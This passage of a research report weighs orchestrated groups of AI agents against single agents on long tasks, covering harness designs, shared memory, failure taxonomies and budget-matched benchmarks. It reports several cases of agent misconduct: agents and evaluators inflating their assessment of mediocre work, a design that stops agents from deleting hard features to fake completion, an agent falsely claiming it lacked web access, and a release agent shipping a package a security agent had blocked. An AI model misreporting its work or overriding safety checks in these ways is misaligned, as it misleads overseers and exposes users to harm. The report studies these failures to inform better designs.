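3. It picks one unfinished item from the feature list, "each film appears once".
4. It merges the duplicate titles, opens the page in an automated browser and confirms that each film now appears once.
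5. It saves the new version in Git, marks the feature as passing and updates the progress file for the next agent.

Coding agents may change only whether each feature on the list is marked as passing, so they can't make the project look complete by deleting the hard features. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because agents were less likely to casually edit JSON than ordinary text.

According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality application without this scaffold. But the scaffold runs only one agent at a time, so it is closer to a single agent with good notes than to a planner-executor hierarchy.

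Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log of every event in a run, which the scaffold stores outside the context window. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also look up passages that compaction removed. However, it still has to find the important parts of the log, and saved histories did not improve results in Salle and colleagues' tests.

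### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic followed up with *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a scaffold with three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out most technical detail, because Rajasekaran worried that a mistake in those details would spread through everything the other agents built. The generator writes the program one feature at a time, in stages he calls sprints. The evaluator clicks through the running program in a browser to test it.

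Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on a "contract". They communicate by writing files for each other. One contract for a level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator also grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

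Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 to make a program for designing retro video games, both as a single agent and in a three-agent scaffold. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a summary of Rajasekaran's post, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's program had more features and produced a playable game, although the character could overlap with platforms and one wall was too high to jump over.

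This comparison is weak evidence about orchestration itself. The $200 would have paid for about 22 attempts by the single agent, or for one agent to spend far longer testing and repairing its work. Rajasekaran compared one run of each arrangement and judged the results himself. The planner also enlarged the task, turning one sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, so the two arrangements weren't building the same thing. The post has no estimate of how long either program would have taken a person.

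His attempts to simplify the scaffold are more informative. He first cut it drastically, but it no longer performed as well, so he began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this.

| Part | Problem it addressed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early as it approached its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
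| Sprints and their contracts | The agent lost coherence on a long build | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The generator built too little when given only a short request | Kept |
| Evaluator | The generator missed bugs and overrated its own work | Kept, but moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |

With Opus 4.6, the simplified scaffold built a music production program in about 4 hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't do the task reliably alone.

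If that is right, the benefit of any particular scaffold is temporary. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the context resets "dead weight" on Opus 4.5, though they had been essential one model generation earlier. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reported in July 2026 that the standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude Code had recently shrunk by 80%. Measurements of how much orchestration helps an older model may therefore overstate how much it helps a newer one on the same task, though the newer model could still need the help on harder tasks.

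### Experiments that take shared memory away

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents whose tasks depended on each other. The researchers gave each pair either one shared store or two private ones, and told some agents to recheck their workspace before submitting. They ran the whole experiment in two separate implementations. The table shows how often both agents succeeded when running on GPT-6 Astra.

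| Store | Told to check again | First implementation | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Private | Yes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shared | No | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Private stores were bound to cause failures on tasks designed this way. Surprisingly, removing one instruction, the reminder, hurt performance as much as removing the shared memory. Every agent checked the store at the start, when it was still empty. Without the reminder, most agents' partners never wrote to it, and when a partner did write, the agent had either already submitted or never checked again. Pairs running Claude Sonnet 5 almost always failed even with the shared store and the reminder, mainly because they rarely wrote to the store.

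Removing memory also lowers performance on more ordinary benchmarks, though by less. *HyMem* (2026) describes a system that separates the planner from detailed work on subtasks and keeps a structured record of milestones, current goals and experience with tools. Without the record, its success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the web-research benchmark, and by 18.6 points on GAIA. The two tests used different models, so the drops aren't directly comparable.

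Agents need a record that is updated as they work. In *AgentWorld* (2026), agents that couldn't communicate did slightly worse when they received a shared plan written by people. Agents can learn their own parts from a plan, but not whether another agent has failed or finished early.

Showing agents everything in memory isn't the best policy either. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a separate memory agent that decides at each step whether to remind the working agent of something. These selective reminders scored 2.8 points higher than always showing the entire memory. The difference is small, but it is consistent with Ruan and colleagues' finding that subagents did best with a selected history.

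These tasks are all fairly short. None of the experiments measures how many more human hours of work a group of agents can complete because of its shared memory.

### Conflicting, outdated and false entries

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists write conflicts and stale reads among the faults developers have reported in deployed agents. A write conflict occurs when two agents open the same task list, each adds an entry, and the second to save overwrites the first one's entry. A stale read occurs when an agent acts on information that another agent has since changed.

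Version control can detect that two agents edited the same lines, but not most conflicts of meaning. For example, Git would accept the change of date format that broke the cinema's attendance code if the two agents edited different files. Only a test of the whole program would find the problem.

*PatchBoard* (2026) prevents some bad entries by having software check each change an agent submits to the shared state against fixed rules before accepting it. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents using this method solved more tasks than agents using a plain board or a structured board without such checks. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) found that success fell by 5.2 to 6.7 points when an agent stopped verifying what it wrote to memory, and by 4.0 to 5.2 points when it could detect an error but couldn't return to the state before it.

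An entry can follow every formatting rule and still be false. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a case from a live system in which a worker crashed before writing its required reports, but the task board still listed its task as done. The board had a "failed" status, but no agent had used it. A second worker, with no memory of the first, was able to continue because the board linked to the files left behind and the agent assigning the work had seen them and wrote better instructions. If the second worker had relied on the "done" status, it might have built on reports that didn't exist.

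In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), groups of agents shared all their beliefs in 60 test setups. With Claude Opus 5, false beliefs entered the shared memory in 42% of the setups, and agents that later read the memory gave false answers to 27% of test questions. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, were 55% and 30%. Using a stronger model therefore did little to prevent false answers once a false belief was in the memory.

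Shared memory can help agents in one search and mislead them in another. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes two web searches by three agents that shared summaries of their work. In one, an agent learned which leads a teammate had already ruled out and was the only one of the three to find the right year. In the other, the summaries made an agent so confident in a wrong answer that it overlooked explicit conditions in the question. Records of failed attempts may be safer to share than proposed answers because they narrow the search without suggesting a conclusion, although a lead ruled out by mistake would also do harm.

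False claims spread because agents rarely check each other's statements. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They found no case in which an agent, unprompted, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When an agent made such a claim, the others accepted it and stopped trying.

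The agents in this study worked for different people or companies and shared no files, so checking a claim was harder for them than for agents with a common repository. But a similar failure occurred inside a single team, in a forecasting system described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Later agents took weak evidence from earlier ones and, without examining it, turned it into a confident probability.

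### What a checking agent sees and when it can reject work

Since agents don't check each other unprompted, many scaffolds assign the job to a separate agent. Cursor used judge agents in its long software projects. How much a checker helps depends first on what it can examine. Anthropic's evaluator had the running program and a list of agreed behaviors, so it didn't have to rely on the generator's reports. However, it couldn't hear the music program's output.

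Early checks add work but stop other agents from building on a mistake. InfoQ (2026) describes a critic agent called Rubber Duck that reviews work after planning, after a complex change, and after tests are written but before they run. Reviewing tests before running them makes sense because bad code can pass a bad test.

The checker also needs to be able to stop the work. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. In Anthropic's first version, a failed grade sent the sprint back to the generator. A scaffold can enforce that rule in ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on another agent agreeing with the verdict.

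Some checkers run an objective test, such as comparing a program's attendance figures with known totals. The test gives the same result for the same program every time, and a persuasive explanation from the worker can't change it. Other checkers act as judges and give an opinion, which may be the only option for questions such as whether a page is pleasant to use.

AI agents tend to be lenient when they judge work. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. In early runs, a separate evaluator was also lenient, identifying real problems but then reasoning that they didn't matter and approving the work. He spent several rounds comparing its verdicts with his own and rewriting its instructions, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. He nevertheless found it far easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its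 own work.

Suppose a worker gets a part right 70% of the time and redoes each rejected part until a checker accepts it. If the checker accepts 95% of good parts and rejects 80% of bad ones, about 92% of accepted parts are good, and a ten-part project has no bad parts 42% of the time. If a more lenient checker rejects only 30% of bad parts, those figures drop to 76% and 6%. A long project can therefore pass every review and still almost certainly contain a bad part.

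*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information, which supports using tests. But it also cites findings that many apparent successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or solutions that had leaked into the training data. Willison reports that Anthropic's team increasingly relies on automated review for the outer layers of Claude Code, while people still review critical changes.

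In controlled experiments, errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents but 4.4-fold in groups with a central coordinator. Checking by the coordinator may partly explain the difference.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known study of how groups of agents go wrong is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, on tasks that included programming and mathematics. Human experts read a sample of the records and drew up a list of failure types, and a language model then labelled the full set. The table shows each type's share of all failures counted. A run can contain more than one failure.

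| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
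| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifying partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Lost history, ignored input and withheld information together make up less than 6% of the failures. The most common failures, such as repeating steps or disobeying the task, can also happen to a single agent. Because the taxonomy has no single-agent runs for comparison, it can't show how many of these failures orchestration caused. The percentages also don't show which failure ruined a run. A repeated step may only waste money, while one wrong approval can spoil the result.

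Many of the frameworks already had a checking agent, but its checks were often superficial. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, approved a chess program after checking that the code compiled, without testing whether the program followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the frameworks. The percentages show how many tasks each version completed.

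| Framework and tasks | Original | Clearer instructions | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short functions (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, math problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |

For ChatDev, the changed structure repeated the review until a supervising agent confirmed that the program was finished. This gave the largest gain, but that was five more successful programs out of 32, which could easily be chance, and most still failed. Adding a separate verifier to AG2 helped less than rewriting its instructions. Better checking seems useful, but these changes didn't make either framework reliable.

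The runs used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to investigations by newer models and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type of failure. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some association is unavoidable, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually failed to notice the error. Still, the rates in successful runs differ widely between models, which suggests that some models verify much more carefully than others.

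Shekkizhar and colleagues' results suggest that some failures persist in even newer models. Lead agents often submitted their work before the agents they had consulted replied, and this became more common in larger teams. Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it. The researchers labeled these failures largely through automated analysis, and they make no claim about how frequent each one is. But in their runs, agents checked facts only when the system forced them to, for example when a program compared two results and rejected the mismatch. Stronger models apparently don't yet check facts on their own, so people who design groups of agents have to build those checks in.

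## One agent against many in controlled experiments

Extra agents, checks and retries all use computation, and a model often does better with more computation even when it works alone. A group may therefore beat a single agent because of how it divides and checks the work, or simply because it used more computation. To separate these explanations, researchers compare the two at a matched budget, which allows each to use the same amount of computation.

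### How extra spending can look like teamwork

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which a lead agent plans a search and starts subagents that pursue different questions in parallel. On the company's internal test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. But groups typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many, so the group probably used nearly four times as many tokens as Opus 4 alone. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp. This correlation doesn't show how much a single agent would have gained from the same number of tokens, but Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

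*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a cleaner example, using data from Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a simple vote over the answers of five copies of the model was right 74.7% of the time. When the five copies then debated the question, their accuracy fell to 71.5%, about 3 points below the vote, even though the debate took more computation.

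*PACE* proposes a rule for comparing a group of coordinating agents with a baseline without communication. An experiment can show that coordination helps only if the baseline used at least as many resources as the group. It can rule out a gain if the baseline performed as well as the group while using no more resources. Resources can mean thinking tokens, all tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts or tool calls. An experiment can rarely match all of these, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results.

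Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 group configurations from nine published studies. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the baseline could combine several independent answers. On average, the groups scored 4.2 points lower than baselines with several answers or a matched budget, but only 1.2 points lower than baselines with matched resources alone. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages don't describe the whole literature. Many of the comparisons also involve debates over exam-style questions, which have little in common with dividing up a software project.

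### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

One of the nine studies compared arrangements on tasks that require agents to act. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latest preprint covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of six benchmarks and one of five arrangements:

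- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A central coordinator divides the task among agents over several rounds and combines their results. This is the closest to a planner-executor hierarchy.
- Decentralized agents send messages to each other and debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its agents can also message each other.

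The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Central coordinator | Best group score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (coordinator) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 (hybrid) |
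| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 (hybrid) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 (decentralized) |

Kim and colleagues report changes relative to the single agent's score. The largest gain was 80.8%, in financial analysis, where the single agent scored 34.9% and the group with a coordinator scored 63.1%. The largest loss was 70.0%, on PlanCraft, where the single agent's success rate was 56.8% and the independent agents' was 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and groups was −0.3%.

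Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. PlanCraft tasks, by contrast, are sequences of dependent steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the blocks on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In one example, the coordinated group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft. The group spent its budget on messages about this three-step task.

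PlanCraft therefore measures the loss from dividing work that should stay with one agent. A planner that could leave such a task to one agent would avoid most of this loss, but the experiment fixed how the agents were arranged. The gain in finance is also limited as evidence about long tasks, because much of that work splits into separate searches, which METR wouldn't count as a long task. On SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to METR's software tasks, every group of agents scored lower than the single agent.

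The tasks were also short. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, and systems used about 4,800 tokens for reasoning per attempt. Salle and colleagues' agents first compacted their contexts at 160,000 tokens, far above this size, so the subagents' fresh contexts had little chance to help. The results mostly show the drawbacks of coordination without one of its main potential benefits.

The budgets weren't fully equal either. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens and the maximum number of iterations, but coordinated groups took 27.7 turns. The groups had nearly the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens should have favoured the groups, so the lack of an average gain is more striking.

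Going from three agents to six would nearly triple the number of turns, according to a curve fitted to the averages for each arrangement. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, groups of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. Results were less clear-cut in a separate test with up to nine agents, where Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best in groups of seven.

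They also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In systems with a central coordinator, pairing a weak coordinator with strong subagents worked better than the reverse for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, this mixture scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong, although a gap of that size on 100 questions could be chance. Ruan and colleagues found the opposite on GAIA, where using a weak orchestrator lowered their system's score by 23 points. Their orchestrator had to design each subagent and choose its context, so the orchestrator's mistakes may have done more damage there.

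### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues' best-known estimates are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and agents under a central coordinator 4.4 times. They used the tokens in the records of runs to estimate how much extra work resulted from errors that spread through a group, so the figures are not ratios of failed tasks.

The differences in task failure rates were much smaller. Averaged over all benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, coordinated groups 53.7%, and independent agents 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

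A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. Agents left out previously established information in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% at baseline. Coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% in hybrid groups. Coordinated groups solved no more tasks overall, apparently because the overhead of coordination offset the benefit of catching errors.

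### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Based on their results, Kim and colleagues recommend adding agents only when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. If this rule held for long tasks, it would favour orchestration where it is most needed, because a single agent's success rate falls below 45% on tasks slightly longer than its 50% time horizon.

The rule comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. The term for the number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040. The term that combines the number of agents with the single agent's score has a coefficient of −0.236, so the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent gets better. The two cancel when the single agent's score, in standardized units, is

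0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%.

The location of this threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the threshold 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score at the low end and 0.7 above it at the high end. The paper calls the saturation effect its most robust finding, but the term that passed its strictest test shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does well. The combined term, which produces the threshold, did not pass the test that accounts for having only six benchmarks.

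The statistical model's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. A simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it.

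The data behind the rule also include exceptions. A coordinator lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored well below 45%, and decentralized groups raised it on Workbench, where single agents scored well above 45%. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 15 of 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, but this check used the best of the four groups for each pair, so someone who has to choose one arrangement in advance would do worse.

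### Testing the threshold on customer service

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule in a setting where agents learn the facts as they work. In its benchmark, a language model plays the airline, retail and telecom customers who talk with the agent. In "dual-control" telecom tasks, the customer can also act, for example by changing settings on a phone, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions.

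The group had three agents running the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the company's rules. The researchers counted the tokens that agents wrote, including hidden reasoning, but not the tokens they read, because a group would read the same instructions many times. The single agent had no token limit. The group could write up to four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use, which was a generous limit.

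The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairs of a model and a customer-service domain that passed the mechanical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 30.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of telecom tasks alone and 10.7% as a group. Runs in which the group used up its budget accounted for 74% of the loss.

The threshold rule correctly predicted that the group would lose in every case where the single agent scored above 45%, but the simpler rule that a single agent always wins was also right in those cases. In the two cases clearly below 45%, the threshold rule predicted gains, but the group lost by 13 and 22 points.

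Yang and Shi then removed the spending limit for these two cases and a third close to 45%. They also tested a single agent that went through a planning and reviewing step in each turn, under the same limit as the group. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task and model | Plain single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Group | Group without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
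| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.0 |

Without a limit, the Gemini group matched the plain single agent, but its typical run used 5.5 times as many tokens. Planning and reviewing within one context did no detectable harm, so the losses on telecom tasks seem to come from splitting the work among agents or from a flaw in how this group was built.

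The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database agent's tools, so it ordered actions with tools that didn't exist or with the wrong parameters. This was a serious flaw, and the database agent followed exactly only 25% of its orders to change data. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% (13 of 18 orders), but the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. The result is strong evidence against applying the 45% rule blindly, but weaker evidence about what a good hierarchy could achieve, because better-built groups might do much better.

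The study also explains why a group's gain can appear to shrink as the single agent improves, even if ability has no effect. Suppose single agents of equal ability take a short test. A lucky high score leaves the group little room for a gain, while an unlucky low score makes the group's gain look larger. A plot of the gain against the single agent's score then slopes downward because of luck alone. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on the other domains. Their estimate still sloped downward, but its interval was wide enough to include both no relationship and a steep decline.

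### Whether messages can only lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win at equal budgets. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that agents in a group write from that context. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

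I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages based on a context can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. An agent with the full context could also write the same messages to itself and answer from them, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the group's.

The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models don't, and that a group's messages may be more useful than a long context full of distractions. Once the model effectively works from a degraded version of *C*, the inequality no longer determines which arrangement has more information.

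Long tasks also break the assumption because, after compaction, a single agent works from a summary, which is itself a message written from *C*. Both arrangements then have incomplete information, and the theorem doesn't determine which has the better information. Subagents can also bring in material that a single agent would never have had room to read. The theorem also covers only the information available, not the work of using it. *PACE* points out that a model can improve by spending more computation on the same evidence, and that communication is one way to do this.

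Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a person through a film and then that person's birthplace. Each model had the same budget of thinking tokens whether it ran as a single agent or as a group of agents. Depending on the setup, the agents in a group split the question into steps or parts, took on different roles, debated, or chose among independent answers. The models had no tools, and a person could answer such questions in minutes.

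With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for debate, 37.6% for agents working through the steps in order and 34.2% for agents working on parts in parallel. With only 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but the researchers discount this result because the models could hardly reason with so few tokens. They report that with more than 100 tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

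The *PACE* audit puts the single agent's average lead over groups in this study at only 0.7 points. Matching budgets was also difficult with the Gemini models, because single agents tended to write far less visible thinking than the budget allowed, while groups produced more by making several calls. These experiments are good evidence that splitting a short question among agents brings no advantage, but they provide little evidence about work that overflows a context window.

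*PACE* tested a case where agents do have different information. In this synthetic task, five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, while six criteria favouring the right one were split among them, two per agent. The agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

After debating, the group chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which was better than a vote without discussion (7.7%) but worse than guessing (25%). A single call with all the evidence was correct 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. When evidence is divided among agents, they have to share it, which a single agent doesn't need to do. These agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might share more, but the failure resembles that of the cinema's subagent that leaves the refunds out of its report.

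### A search for better groups

The main contrary result comes from *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model designs a new group of agents for each task. EvoMAS starts from a pool of existing designs, each specifying the agents' instructions, tools, models and connections. It picks a few that suit the task, runs them and has a language model judge the results. It then changes one part of a design or combines two designs, and tries again. After several rounds, it uses the design with the highest score and adds it to the pool for later tasks.

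Hu and colleagues compared this with other ways of spending the same tokens on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Arrangement | Tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One agent, one attempt | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One agent in a loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 6 attempts | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 10 attempts | 40 million | 37.8% |
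| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | One agent in a loop | 31 million | 71.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1% |

Running the older model's single agent in a loop used more than twelve times as many tokens and solved no more tasks. Having a model choose among ten attempts added about 4 points, while EvoMAS added 9 points with fewer tokens. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS also improved on a single agent that scored far above the 45% threshold.

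The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't quite fair, because EvoMAS by default uses the newer Claude 4 Sonnet to design the groups. The result for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more convincing because the same model designed the groups and ran the agents in them. But EvoMAS also learned from earlier tasks, while the single agent started afresh each time. In a test without this learning, EvoMAS led a single agent by 3.8 points (40.4% against 36.6%).

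It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from agents working together. EvoMAS makes several different attempts at each task and uses feedback from one to plan the next, which could help a single agent too. In some cases, the search produced designs with about 70% fewer agents than its starting designs. A fairer baseline would let the same search adjust a single agent's instructions and tools, with the same judge and the same memory of earlier tasks.

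Fixed designs did less well in the same experiments. MetaGPT, a framework that gives agents the roles of a software company, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33.6% to 40.9%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the single agent solved 56.4% and MetaGPT solved 43.8%. This fits the 45% rule, but EvoMAS's gain with Claude 4.5 Sonnet doesn't. The rule may describe groups with a fixed design better than groups that adapt to the task.

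METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how much EvoMAS's gain could extend the time horizon. A rise from 71.4% to 79.1% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. If METR's average slope of 0.6 applied to these tasks, the time horizon would be about 1.6 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, new models bring the same increase in about two and a half months.

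### Scores at different levels of spending

EvoMAS points to a problem with testing at equal budgets. If a single agent stops improving after 2 million tokens, giving it another 27 million makes the budgets equal without helping it. Someone who wants to know the longest task a model can complete may not care that a group of agents costs ten times as much, as long as the group can do something a single agent can't do on any budget. Anthropic's explanation of its research system fits this view, because a group that can use more tokens well has a real advantage.

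A comparison at one budget can't settle the question, so researchers need to measure both arrangements at several budgets. The table shows made-up 50% time horizons for the same model.

| Spending per task | One agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| $100 | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| $1,000 | 6 hours | 10 hours |

Two experiments could correctly reach opposite conclusions, because the single agent would do better at $100 and the group would do better at $1,000. Orchestration would extend the longest task the model could complete from 6 hours to 10, but only for users willing to spend well over $100. If the single agent instead reached 10 hours at $1,000, the group's apparent advantage over a single agent with a smaller budget would come entirely from the extra spending. METR's runs have token limits, so each published time horizon is one point on a curve of task length against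 spending.

The single-agent curve should show results from the best known way of using each budget. After a loop stops helping, separate attempts, a vote or a fresh start from the saved files may still improve the result, as the ten attempts did in the EvoMAS experiment. *PACE* defines its baseline this way, as the best result that any arrangement can achieve with given resources when separate attempts don't communicate. An experiment that tries only one such method may set the baseline too low, so a group of agents that beats it could still do worse than another way of using the same model.

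Hu and colleagues plotted part of such a curve for BBEH-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The single agent levelled off near 29%, even with a million tokens. Majority voting peaked at around 360,000 tokens and then got worse, while EvoMAS reached 44.5% and was still improving. This pattern would justify paying for a group, although it comes from an older model and fairly short problems. In Yang and Shi's telecom results, by contrast, a group needed 5.5 times the tokens to match a single agent.

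For long software projects, Lyu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a curve of performance against budget. In it, subagents had no advantage at equal cost over a single agent with fresh contexts. The single agent hadn't clearly stopped improving, so the runs don't show whether subagents would outperform it with a much larger budget.

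## What time-horizon measurements show about subagents

METR's task suite measures task length in human working time, which none of the controlled experiments in the last section did. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR used the suite to compare four scaffolds, two of which can run subagents. The comparison was meant to answer a common doubt about METR's published time horizons. METR takes most of its measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and sceptics expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better because their developers have worked so hard to make them good at software engineering.

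### Four scaffolds, two models

| Scaffold | Model tested | How it works | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Claude Opus 4.5 | One loop: act, see the result, act again | None |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | A main loop with elaborate prompts and to-do lists | The main agent can start them to search code or plan next steps |
| Triframe | GPT-5 | Several model calls decide on each action | An advisor, several actors and several raters before every action |
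| Codex | GPT-5 | One loop with elaborate prompts, to-do lists and a more sophisticated file editor | None |

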